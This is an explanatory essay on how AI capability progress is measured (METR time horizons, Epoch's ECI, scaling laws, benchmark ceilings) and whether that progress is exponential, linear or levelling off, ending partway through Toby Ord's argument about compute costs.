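# Will progress in language models stay exponential, become linear, or stall?

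## How AI capability is measured and what the three curves mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic use these models to build systems that answer questions and write software, and each year's models can do things the previous year's could not. Some forecasters expect progress to be exponential or faster, others expect roughly equal steps each year, and others think progress will soon level off or has already begun to.

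Whether progress looks exponential, linear, or stalled depends on what the vertical axis measures. The same series of models forms a straight line on one widely used chart and an exponential curve on another.

### Three curves

Linear growth adds a constant amount, b, each year, so y = a + bt after t years. Exponential growth multiplies y by a constant factor each year, so y = a × 2^(t/T), where T is the constant doubling time. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, where each gridline stands for ten times the one below.

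Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, also known as a sigmoid:

y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, where the curve is steepest and has reached half of K. The example below uses invented numbers to compare the three curves.

| Year | Linear: 10 + 10t | Exponential: 10 × 2^t | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
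| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 39 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 75 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 139 |
| 6 | 70 | 640 | 393 |
| 8 | 90 | 2,560 | 721 |
| 10 | 110 | 10,240 | 912 |

After three years the exponential and the logistic curve are only about 6% apart, which is less than the error on most measurements of AI. This makes it hard to fit a sigmoid reliably to a young trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also considers a curve that grows faster than the exponential, the hyperbolic y = a + b/(t₀ − t), which becomes infinite at the date t₀.

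### Time horizons

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, which comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. It expresses a model's ability as an amount of human working time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data and describes the procedure in detail.

METR wrote 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. The shortest take a person a few seconds. One of the longer ones, speeding up a Python tool for testing trades, takes programmers about eight hours, the journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

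METR times software engineers on the tasks, typically collecting about four attempts per task. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so two successes of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get a valid human measurement, often because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate. The AI model then gets the same instructions and attempts each task several times without help. Each attempt is scored only on whether it succeeds, not on how long it takes.

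The last step is a logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probability to yes-or-no outcomes. For each model METR fits

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, α reflects the model's overall strength, and β is the rate at which success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At p = 80% the left side is about 1.39, and the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β), which is always shorter. An invented model with α = 4.9 and β = 0.7, with t in minutes, would have a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 32.

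OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes. This means that GPT-4 succeeds about half the time on software tasks, of the kind METR collected, that take a professional about four minutes. The four minutes are the professional's working time, not GPT-4's, and the result applies only to tasks of this kind.

METR does not use release dates in the fit and adds them only when it draws the chart, so the exponential rise over the years is a finding rather than an assumption of the method. Nguyen and Fithian criticise other parts of the method but do not challenge the exponential rise.

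### Capability indexes and scaling laws

A time horizon rests on one collection of tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, pools many benchmarks, that is, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* put the number at nearly 40. The statistics come from item-response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In outline, the model behind the index is

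score = σ(s(C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

where C is the capability of an AI model, D is the difficulty of a benchmark, and s is the benchmark's slope, which is high if small differences in capability produce large differences in score. With s = 1, a model scores 50% on a benchmark that exactly matches its capability, 73% on one that lies one unit below it and 88% on one two units below. A computer searches for the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The fit can therefore place two models that share no benchmark on one scale, as long as other models link their tests.

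The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150, and there is no maximum score. Because every new result changes the joint fit, old scores shift slightly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has a score of 153.99 in one Epoch AI table and 153.06 in another. The ranking of models seems more stable than their exact scores. *Messier* (2026), a paper on a shared collection of test results for AI agents, fitted a simpler statistical model with no slope parameter and found a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI across 74 AI models. Because that comparison used only ranks, it is not evidence about the distances between models.

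Scaling laws concern another quantity, the error that a model makes when it predicts text. Developers train models of increasing size and fit the error with a power law such as

L = E + A × C^(−k)

where C now stands for training compute (the computation spent making the model), E is the error that no amount of compute removes, and A and k are constants from the fit. Similar laws hold for the number of parameters and the amount of data. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the removable part of the error by the same proportion. If k were 0.05, that proportion would be 11%, and halving the removable error would take about a million times the compute. The law relates error to inputs. It contains no dates, and no term for what a model with a given error can do, so it yields a forecast of capability only in combination with assumptions about both.

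### The same progress on two scales

Suppose that the best ECI score in the world rises by 15 points a year, and that every 5 points go with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Then after t years

ECI = 150 + 15t

80% horizon = H × 2^(15t/5) = H × 2^(3t)

where H is the horizon at the start. That makes three doublings a year, or one every four months. With an arbitrary start at 150 points and 30 minutes, the two columns run as follows.

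| Months | ECI | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 30 minutes |
| 4 | 155 | 1 hour |
| 8 | 160 | 2 hours |
| 12 | 165 | 4 hours |
| 24 | 180 | 32 hours |

The middle column is linear growth and the right-hand column is exponential growth, for the same models over the same two years.

Both inputs need checking. Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A later Epoch AI analysis describes the rise since September 2024 as linear, at 14 points a year. This is consistent with the scores in that analysis, where GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of about 15 points a year. The 90% confidence interval on the second score alone allows a pace of anywhere from 11 to 19. Using 14 points a year changes the doubling time in the example only slightly, to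 4.3 months.

The conversion rate of 5 points per doubling is much less certain. Epoch AI offers it as a rough correspondence "at the time of ECI's launch" and does not state whether it means the 50% or the 80% horizon. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives it as a rule of thumb for the 80% horizon among the models that METR tested. The choice of horizon would not matter if β were the same for all models, because the 50% and 80% horizons would then keep a fixed ratio and double together. But METR's headline method gives each model its own β, so the two horizons can grow at different rates.

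One can test the rule on the 50% reading by setting the horizons that Lee lists beside the ECI scores of the same models.

| Model | ECI | 50% horizon | ECI points per doubling since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 4 minutes | |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 40 minutes | 5.0 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 3 hours | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.0 | 12 hours | 2.5 |

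The rule fits the first interval almost exactly and then gets less accurate. It would have put Claude Opus 4.6 at about six hours, which is half of METR's central estimate but still within its confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Epoch AI found that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in 2024, while growth in the log of METR's horizon sped up by only 40%. Under a fixed conversion rate the two percentages would be equal, so the gap implies that each doubling of the horizon came to require more ECI points, whereas the low figure for Opus 4.6 suggests fewer. The conversion is probably good enough to show how linear growth in the ECI can correspond to exponential growth in the horizon, but METR's directly measured doubling times are a better guide to how fast the horizon is growing.

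The choice of scale also affects how progress in chess programs looks. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, charts the programs' Elo ratings from the 1980s on. The ratings rose along a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, while the computing power behind the programs grew exponentially. Elo ratings are logarithmic, with every 100 points multiplying the odds of winning by about 1.8, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent grew exponentially over the same period. The post takes the straight line as a sign that exponential inputs bring only linear output, but the output looks linear because it is measured in Elo points.

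The choice of axis can also be easy to miss. When Epoch AI tested which curve best fits METR's data, it first took the logarithm of the horizon. In that analysis, "linear" therefore means that the horizon grows exponentially, and "exponential" means that it grows double exponentially, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

### Tests with a top score

Many reports of progress quote only the percentage that a model scored on a benchmark, not an index or a horizon. A percentage cannot grow exponentially for long. A score that starts at 5% reaches 80% after four doublings, and a fifth would take it past 100%.

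Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions in subjects as varied as chemistry and law, came out in early 2025. The best model at the time scored 13.4%, according to Lee, and by April 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 had reached 44.7%. The top score more than tripled in little over a year, but it cannot triple again because the maximum is 100%. Gains on the test will shrink as scores approach that limit, whatever happens to the models' abilities.

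The logistic function in the ECI shows how steady gains in ability can produce uneven gains in test scores. If ability starts 3 units below the test's difficulty and rises in equal steps of 1.5 units, the scores are 5%, 18%, 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. The gain per step grows to 32 percentage points and then shrinks to 4 entirely because of how the test converts ability into scores.

The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020 with four answer choices per question. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1, in 2025, 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

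METR's time horizon has no maximum value, but the longest task in its collection takes about 30 hours. When a model solves the hardest tasks, the result is an estimate with almost no upper limit rather than a flat line, which is why the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is so wide. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move that model's estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one human attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and it may be hard to find anyone willing to do it. The ECI avoids a ceiling by adding harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum scores on old ones, so it depends on people continuing to write new benchmarks.

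### The missing interval scale

Saying that progress has sped up or slowed down means comparing the sizes of different steps. This requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Celsius temperature is an interval scale, but the Mohs scale of mineral hardness is only ordinal. It ranks minerals by which scratches which, and the step from 9 (corundum) to 10 (diamond) is far larger than the step from 8 to 9. Any other numbers that kept the minerals in the same order would fit the scratch tests equally well.

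There is a good case that measures of AI capability, too, can rank models without measuring the gaps between them. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that "in theory" a jump of 10 points is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. This relies on the logistic function used in the fit, which assumes that moving from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as moving from 73% to 88%. No experiment established this, and a different S-shaped function can fit the scores about as well while spacing the models differently. The fit also assumes that all benchmarks share one curve, apart from shifting and stretching. If each benchmark can have its own rising curve, the scores determine only the order of the models.

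Hours look more solid, since they have a true zero and real multiples. The weak link is the one between hours and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line assumption with a flexible curve, shared by all 26 AI models in their data, and predicted held-out results better than METR's version did. Their curve is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. (Even this finding leans on the logistic function, which supplies their unit of difficulty.)

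If hours are read directly as capability, each doubling also adds as much capability as everything before it. Lee notes that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, a model only two months older. Taken literally, those two months brought as much progress as the whole history of computing up to GPT-5.2, which hardly anyone believes. The obvious fix is to take logarithms, which turns the exponential back into a line. The logarithm may also be a better measure of ability. If the time people need for a task grows exponentially with the task's difficulty, then exponential growth in horizons and linear growth in ability describe the same progress.

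Defenders of the time horizon can fairly answer some of these objections on economic grounds. Employers pay by the hour, and a system that can finish jobs twice as long may be worth about twice as much to them. If so, hours are the right thing to measure and don't need to be converted into "ability". But this argument covers only economic use, and it holds only as far as the lengths of METR's tasks carry over to real workplaces.

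The choice of tests also distorts the curves, whichever axis is used. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all of which lean heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers have concentrated their training. It found none on a fourth, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but had only about a year of earlier data to compare against. If benchmark designers turn to mathematics and code at the same time as developers do, the measures favour what the new models are best at. This could account for part of the 2024 speed-up, even if the ECI and METR's horizon agree, since both may have the same bias.

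Whether capability itself grows linearly or exponentially depends on the scale used to plot it, and so far nobody has shown which scale is the right one. An exponential becomes a straight line when plotted as log(y), and a logistic curve does when plotted as log(y/(K − y)), so all three columns of the first table above are straight lines on a suitable axis. If new models stop beating old ones, however, the curve is flat on every scale that keeps the order of the models. A sudden change of pace also remains visible under any smooth change of scale, because rescaling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor.

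The claim that AI progress is exponential can't be tested until its author says what is doubling. A testable version is that METR's 80% time horizon will double every four months through 2027. A forecast about a time horizon also has to state the success rate and the set of tasks, because changing either one changes the horizon.

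## The view that progress stays exponential or speeds up

People who expect exponential progress point to the length of the software tasks that the best model can finish, which has kept doubling for seven years, through several generations of models and a large change in how companies train them. METR describes this growth as a steady exponential. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects growth to be faster than exponential, with the doubling time shrinking as AI systems take over more of the research. In November 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote that it seems like "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", as quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace.

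The evidence for a constant doubling time is much better than the evidence for a shrinking one.

### METR's time-horizon series

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon and applied it to models going back to 2019. The 50% horizon was 2.4 seconds for GPT-2, the oldest model, 8.9 seconds for GPT-3 and 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, according to *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that lists METR's first estimates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model when the paper came out in March 2025, reached about 50 minutes. Over that period, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. METR found that an exponential fitted the same data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes new estimates.

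At that point there was little sign of a speed-up. Growth from 2023 to 2025 was within 11% of growth over the whole period. Kwa and colleagues said the trend might have accelerated in 2024, but they based this on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026.

The case for a faster pace became stronger in January 2026, when METR moved to a larger set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It gives these doubling times for the 50% horizon, with confidence intervals in brackets:

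| Models released | First task set | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days (no interval) |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days (no interval) | 89 days (no interval) |

A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. The top right figure combines old and new estimates, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running them on the new tasks.

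The middle row shows how much the choice of tasks affects the measured rate of progress. The two columns cover mostly the same models, but progress looks about 20% faster with the new tasks. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

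In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it estimates time horizons. Its fit had included a penalty on steep curves, which made every model's success rate appear to fall too gently as tasks got longer and raised the 50% horizon for strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent estimates by up to 20% and affected older ones less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours, the figure Aigazine reported in February, to just under 12.

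The correction barely changes the trend. Cutting the newest model's horizon by 20% removes about a third of one doubling, and the horizon had doubled about six times since early 2024. The doubling time would rise from 89 days to roughly 94.

### Epoch AI's comparison of curve shapes

METR assumes the shape of the trend and estimates its rate. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which of eight curves best predicted the results of later models. It used four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools.

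The slowest candidate was a single straight line. Another had separate straight lines for reasoning models and for the rest. (Reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024, write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and companies train them heavily with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.) A third was a straight line with at most one bend, at a date the software chose. The other five curve upwards: a line with a slowly growing logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola.

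Epoch AI scored the candidate curves by expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and predicted the scores of all later models. It then added the next model to the fitting data, refitted and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the series. It measured error by the root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared miss. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead.

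The pair of straight lines ranked first on three of the four measures. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line ranked first. The results were broadly the same across four ways of preparing the data. Epoch AI also tested how easily the ranking would change if it dropped single observations or short stretches of data. By that test, several upward-bending curves came close to the pair of lines on each of the three measures. Epoch AI therefore concluded that progress had sped up but that it could not determine the rate.

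Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, two straight lines mean that the horizon grew exponentially at one rate and then exponentially at another. The result favours METR's reading over that of AI Futures but doesn't rule out the latter.

Cross-validation is a better test than goodness of fit, because a flexible curve can always closely match the data it was fitted to, even if it predicts new data badly. But over six months, most of the candidate curves predict nearly the same thing. Suppose one forecaster expects the horizon to keep doubling every four months. Another expects the same pace at first but thinks it will rise by 49% a year, so that the doubling time falls to 2.7 months after one year and 1.8 after two. Their forecasts differ by 12% after six months and by a factor of nine after two years. METR's interval for a single model often runs from half the estimate to twice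 the estimate, so a six-month test is unlikely to show which forecast is better.

The test windows also overlap, and the change of pace in late 2024 affects nearly all of them, so the many comparisons amount to a single observed speed-up. Epoch AI chose its candidate curves in 2026, knowing that scores had jumped with the first reasoning models, which gave the winning curve an advantage that no forecaster had in June 2024. None of the eight curves has a ceiling, and five cannot bend downwards at all, because Epoch AI restricted their parameters to growth that speeds up or stays steady. The comparison can detect an acceleration that has already happened, but it cannot show when growth will end.

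### The ECI since 2024 and the Mythos Preview jump

The ECI has not clearly bent upward from the line it has followed since 2024, as it should have by now if progress were still speeding up. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), OpenAI's own version of the index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's version. The error on one recent model's score could account for the difference.

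The main evidence that progress has sped up comes from Anthropic. On 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, the company announced Claude Mythos Preview. The new model scored well above the trend line of its predecessors on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index, which uses internal as well as public benchmarks. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) reports that the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, if it breaks at Opus 4.6. The second estimate depends on a single model after the break. On Anthropic's chart, the jump is about 8 points, or six months of progress at the old rate, whereas a factor of 4.28 over two months implies more than eight months.

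Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, collected the opposing evidence in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). Epoch AI had not published a score, but outside estimates put Mythos Preview at about 161 on the public ECI, close to the trend. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that the estimate is not an independent measurement, because it only converts Anthropic's own numbers to Epoch AI's scale. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high, since Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

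The two readings differ mostly in what they compare the model with. A line that starts from GPT-5's 150 points and rises by 14 or 15 a year reaches about 157 in February 2026 and 160 in April. Opus 4.6 scored 155, about two points below that line, and Mythos Preview scored about a point above it. Mythos Preview was a leap for Anthropic, but in the field as a whole it meant that a company that had been slightly behind had caught up.

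Todd thinks the most plausible explanations for the steeper slope are a fluke or catch-up, and an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests a much bigger model, and no company can increase model size that much every few months. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and would not say whether the steeper slope would last. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the earlier trend line.

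Later releases have made the catch-up explanation harder to defend in Anthropic's case. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the company's public models alone still fit a single step at Mythos Preview, but that its unreleased models point to a steeper slope. METR's November assessment of Anthropic puts that slope at 1.9 times the rate before October 2025. The underlying scores come from Anthropic and cover only that company. A lasting increase in the slope of the public ECI would be stronger evidence, but it has not appeared yet.

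### Why the doubling time might shrink

Forecasters who expect faster-than-exponential growth have arguments beyond the charts. One is that AI will speed up AI research, though this depends on how much research effort each further gain requires. Another, which Todd reports many people believe, is that a system that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks of work should also manage several months, because the longer job needs the same skills.

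A simple model shows why this would bend the curve. Suppose a system makes m mistakes per hour of task and repairs a share r of them, and that any mistake it fails to repair ruins the job. It then completes a task of t hours with probability

p = e^(−m(1 − r)t)

and its 50% horizon is 0.69 / (m(1 − r)). Let m be 0.69, so that the horizon is 10 hours when the system repairs 90% of its mistakes. If r now rises in equal steps of 2.5 percentage points, the horizon goes from 10 hours to 13, 20 and 40, and at the next step, where r reaches 100%, it is infinite. Equal gains in the skill of repairing mistakes give hyperbolic growth in the horizon.

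Each assumption is open to doubt. The remaining mistakes are likely to be the hardest to notice, so r may rise more slowly as it approaches 100%. Longer projects may also demand different skills. One of Todd's readers objects that a junior developer who can deliver a feature in several weeks can't necessarily plan and guide a million-line project. That objection seems right about people, and nobody has shown that AI models are different. The hyperbola also fitted METR's data up to March 2025 worse than the plain exponential did.

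### The argument from the track record

Many people expect the trend to continue because it has already continued past several points at which informed observers expected it to slow. Epoch AI dates the speed-up it found to 2024, when, as Todd notes, many were saying that training ever larger models had hit a wall. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to the seven-month pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Soon afterwards, METR measured Opus 4.6 at more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5.

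Forecasters who took the trend seriously have also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the software engineering predictions she made on 14 January 2026 had proved "much too conservative" within weeks. *Think Fast*, a study of what models can do without a chain of thought, used data up to April 2026 to forecast a 50% horizon of 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Its follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, estimates that OpenAI's 2026 model is probably already at 15 to 40 minutes, though the full range is 8 minutes to an hour and the model came close to exhausting the study's tasks.

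This record of failed predictions counts against anyone who said that progress would stop in 2024 or 2025, but it is weaker evidence about 2028. The predictions are not independent trials, because they all failed during one period in which companies were rapidly increasing their computing power. If that growth drove the trend, we can't use the record to predict what happens when the growth slows.

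The recent slope also depends on few models. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 11 models that set a record on release, and two of those are GPT-4 versions from 2023. That leaves at most nine for estimating the doubling time since 2024, and METR gives no uncertainty interval for that estimate. The choice of starting point also has a large effect. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in its March 2023 version and 3.6 minutes in its November 2023 version, so the longest horizon barely changed for eight months. Measured up to Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 320 minutes, the doubling time is 5.0 months from the March version but 3.8 months from the November version, because the later start leaves out the flat period.

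The 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, released some ten weeks apart, the 50% horizon rose from 4.9 to 12.0 hours, a doubling time of less than two months. The 80% horizon rose from 49 to 70 minutes, a doubling time of almost five months. In 2025 the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, and for Opus 4.6 it is about a tenth. Part of this gap is an artefact of METR's logistic curve, which gives almost no probability to failures on very easy tasks. Models do occasionally fail them, and this makes the fitted curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. The true pace is probably between the two rates.

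METR's estimated doubling times change little when uncertainty about human task times is taken into account. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some times come from very few attempts and others are guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty throughout the calculation, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons changed far more, because a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that scales all horizons equally doesn't affect the doubling time, but an error that grows with task length could. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional. The analysis could not test for this.

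### The limits of METR's task suite

One of the METR paper's authors recalled, in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, that METR began by making the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was reasonable while models failed at most of the long tasks. METR's February 2026 progress report called even the enlarged suite "nearly saturated". The suite has no task over 30 hours, and people have been timed on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

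Few tasks are longer than the horizon of Opus 4.6, so the estimate of that horizon depends heavily on choices that would otherwise be minor. METR examines several of these choices in its analysis of its modelling assumptions.

| Choice | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjust for noise in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
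| Use only tasks that METR has not published | 7 h 11 min |
| Adjust for noise and use only unpublished tasks | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls by three hours even though it is credited with successes it did not have. This happens because the curve no longer has to stay shallow to allow for a few failures on trivial tasks. The result in the fourth row depends almost entirely on a handful of published research-engineering tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR believes the scores are legitimate.

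All these values lie within the official interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Most of the alternatives lower the estimate, so 12 hours is more likely to be too high than too low. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that such intervals fail to separate even models as different as GPT-4 and the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet of June 2024. The trend shows up over several years but not from one release to the next. One of the paper's main authors wrote in a 2026 METR note on the method's limits that many people overstate the precision of the measurements.

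In May METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Mythos Preview was the only model that might have shown a bend in the trend, but measurements in that range are no longer reliable enough to show one.

METR has since added much longer tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. These results are the best current evidence that exponential progress continued after the old suite ran out of long enough tasks.

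### What the doubling times imply for the end of 2028

Small differences in the doubling time make a very large difference to the horizon over a few years. The end of 2028 is about 35 months after the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Doubling every 7 months, the pace since 2019, would give 5 doublings in that time and multiply the horizon by 32. Doubling every 4 months would give 8.75 doublings and multiply it by about 430. The table applies both factors to METR's estimates for Opus 4.6, with 40 hours to a working week and 2,000 to a working year.

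| Starting value, February 2026 | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, central estimate: 12 hours | 380 hours (10 weeks) | 5,200 hours (2.6 years) |
| 50% horizon, low end: 5.3 hours | 170 hours (4 weeks) | 2,300 hours (1.1 years) |
| 50% horizon, high end: 60.6 hours | 1,900 hours (almost a year) | 26,000 hours (13 years) |
| 80% horizon, central estimate: 70 minutes | 37 hours (1 week) | 500 hours (3 months) |

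The newsletter Understanding AI made a similar projection with a doubling time of six or seven months. It expects models to be able to complete tasks of four 40-hour weeks in 2028, which agrees with the first column. With METR's doubling time of 89 days, the central estimate would be about 24 working years.

Assuming a doubling time of 4 months instead of 7 changes the forecast by a factor of 13. This is more than the full width of the interval for Opus 4.6, so a better estimate of the pace would narrow the forecast more than a better measurement of today's models. The forecast also depends on the required success rate. Even at the faster pace, a model in late 2028 would complete three-month tasks, not three-year tasks, 80% of the time.

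The faster forecast will be hard to check, because one human attempt at a 5,200-hour task would take more than two and a half years and cost at least $260,000 at METR's rates.

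## The view that progress is linear because each step costs exponentially more compute

The models behind the rising ECI and the lengthening time horizon also used far more computing power each year than the year before. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, thinks this growth explains much of the progress. He argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) that each further step in ability takes several times as much compute as the one before. If he is right, progress is at best linear while companies keep multiplying their compute, and it slows when they stop.

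### From the scaling law to a million-fold cost

Ord begins with a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020. Researchers have fitted better ones since, but the arithmetic of this one is simple. With an exponent of 0.05 and no irreducible part, the loss (the prediction error) falls with training compute as

L = A × C^(−0.05)

Multiplying the compute by x multiplies the loss by x^(−0.05). To halve the loss, x has to satisfy

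x^(−0.05) = 1/2

x^0.05 = 2

x = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576

On OpenAI's chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a million-fold. According to the corresponding laws for data and parameters, the same halving requires about 2,000 times the data or 8,000 times the parameters.

GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Since 70^(−0.05) is 0.81, the law predicts that each jump cut the loss by about 19%, much less than half.

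Ord also restates the law using 1/L as a measure of accuracy, so that compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy. This is polynomial growth, which computer scientists usually consider manageable, but the powers they encounter in practice are rarely higher than 3.

With reasoning models the cost is exponential in the strict sense. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students. The score rises in a straight line on an axis where each step multiplies the compute, so equal gains in percentage points cost equal multiples of compute. Repeated attempts at a problem have a similar pattern of returns. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode went from almost 0% to over 15% with 1,000 retries and to over 30% with a million, according to a passage by Kapoor and colleagues that METR (2026) quotes in a note on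 measures of ability. The first 15 points took a thousand attempts and the next 15 took another 999,000. (One possible reason for such returns is that harder abilities depend on more things at once, and functions of that kind may cost disproportionately more to learn.)

### How exponential spending produces steady gains

Logarithmic returns mean that a score S depends on compute as

S = a + b × log₁₀(C)

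so every tenfold increase in compute adds b points. If companies multiply their compute by g every year, C = C₀ × g^t and

S = a + b × log₁₀(C₀) + (b × log₁₀(g)) × t

which is a straight line in t. If compute stays flat, g is 1, its logarithm is zero and the score stops rising. Adding the same amount of compute every year doesn't help for long either. Going from one unit to two adds 0.30b, but going from nine units to ten adds only 0.05b.

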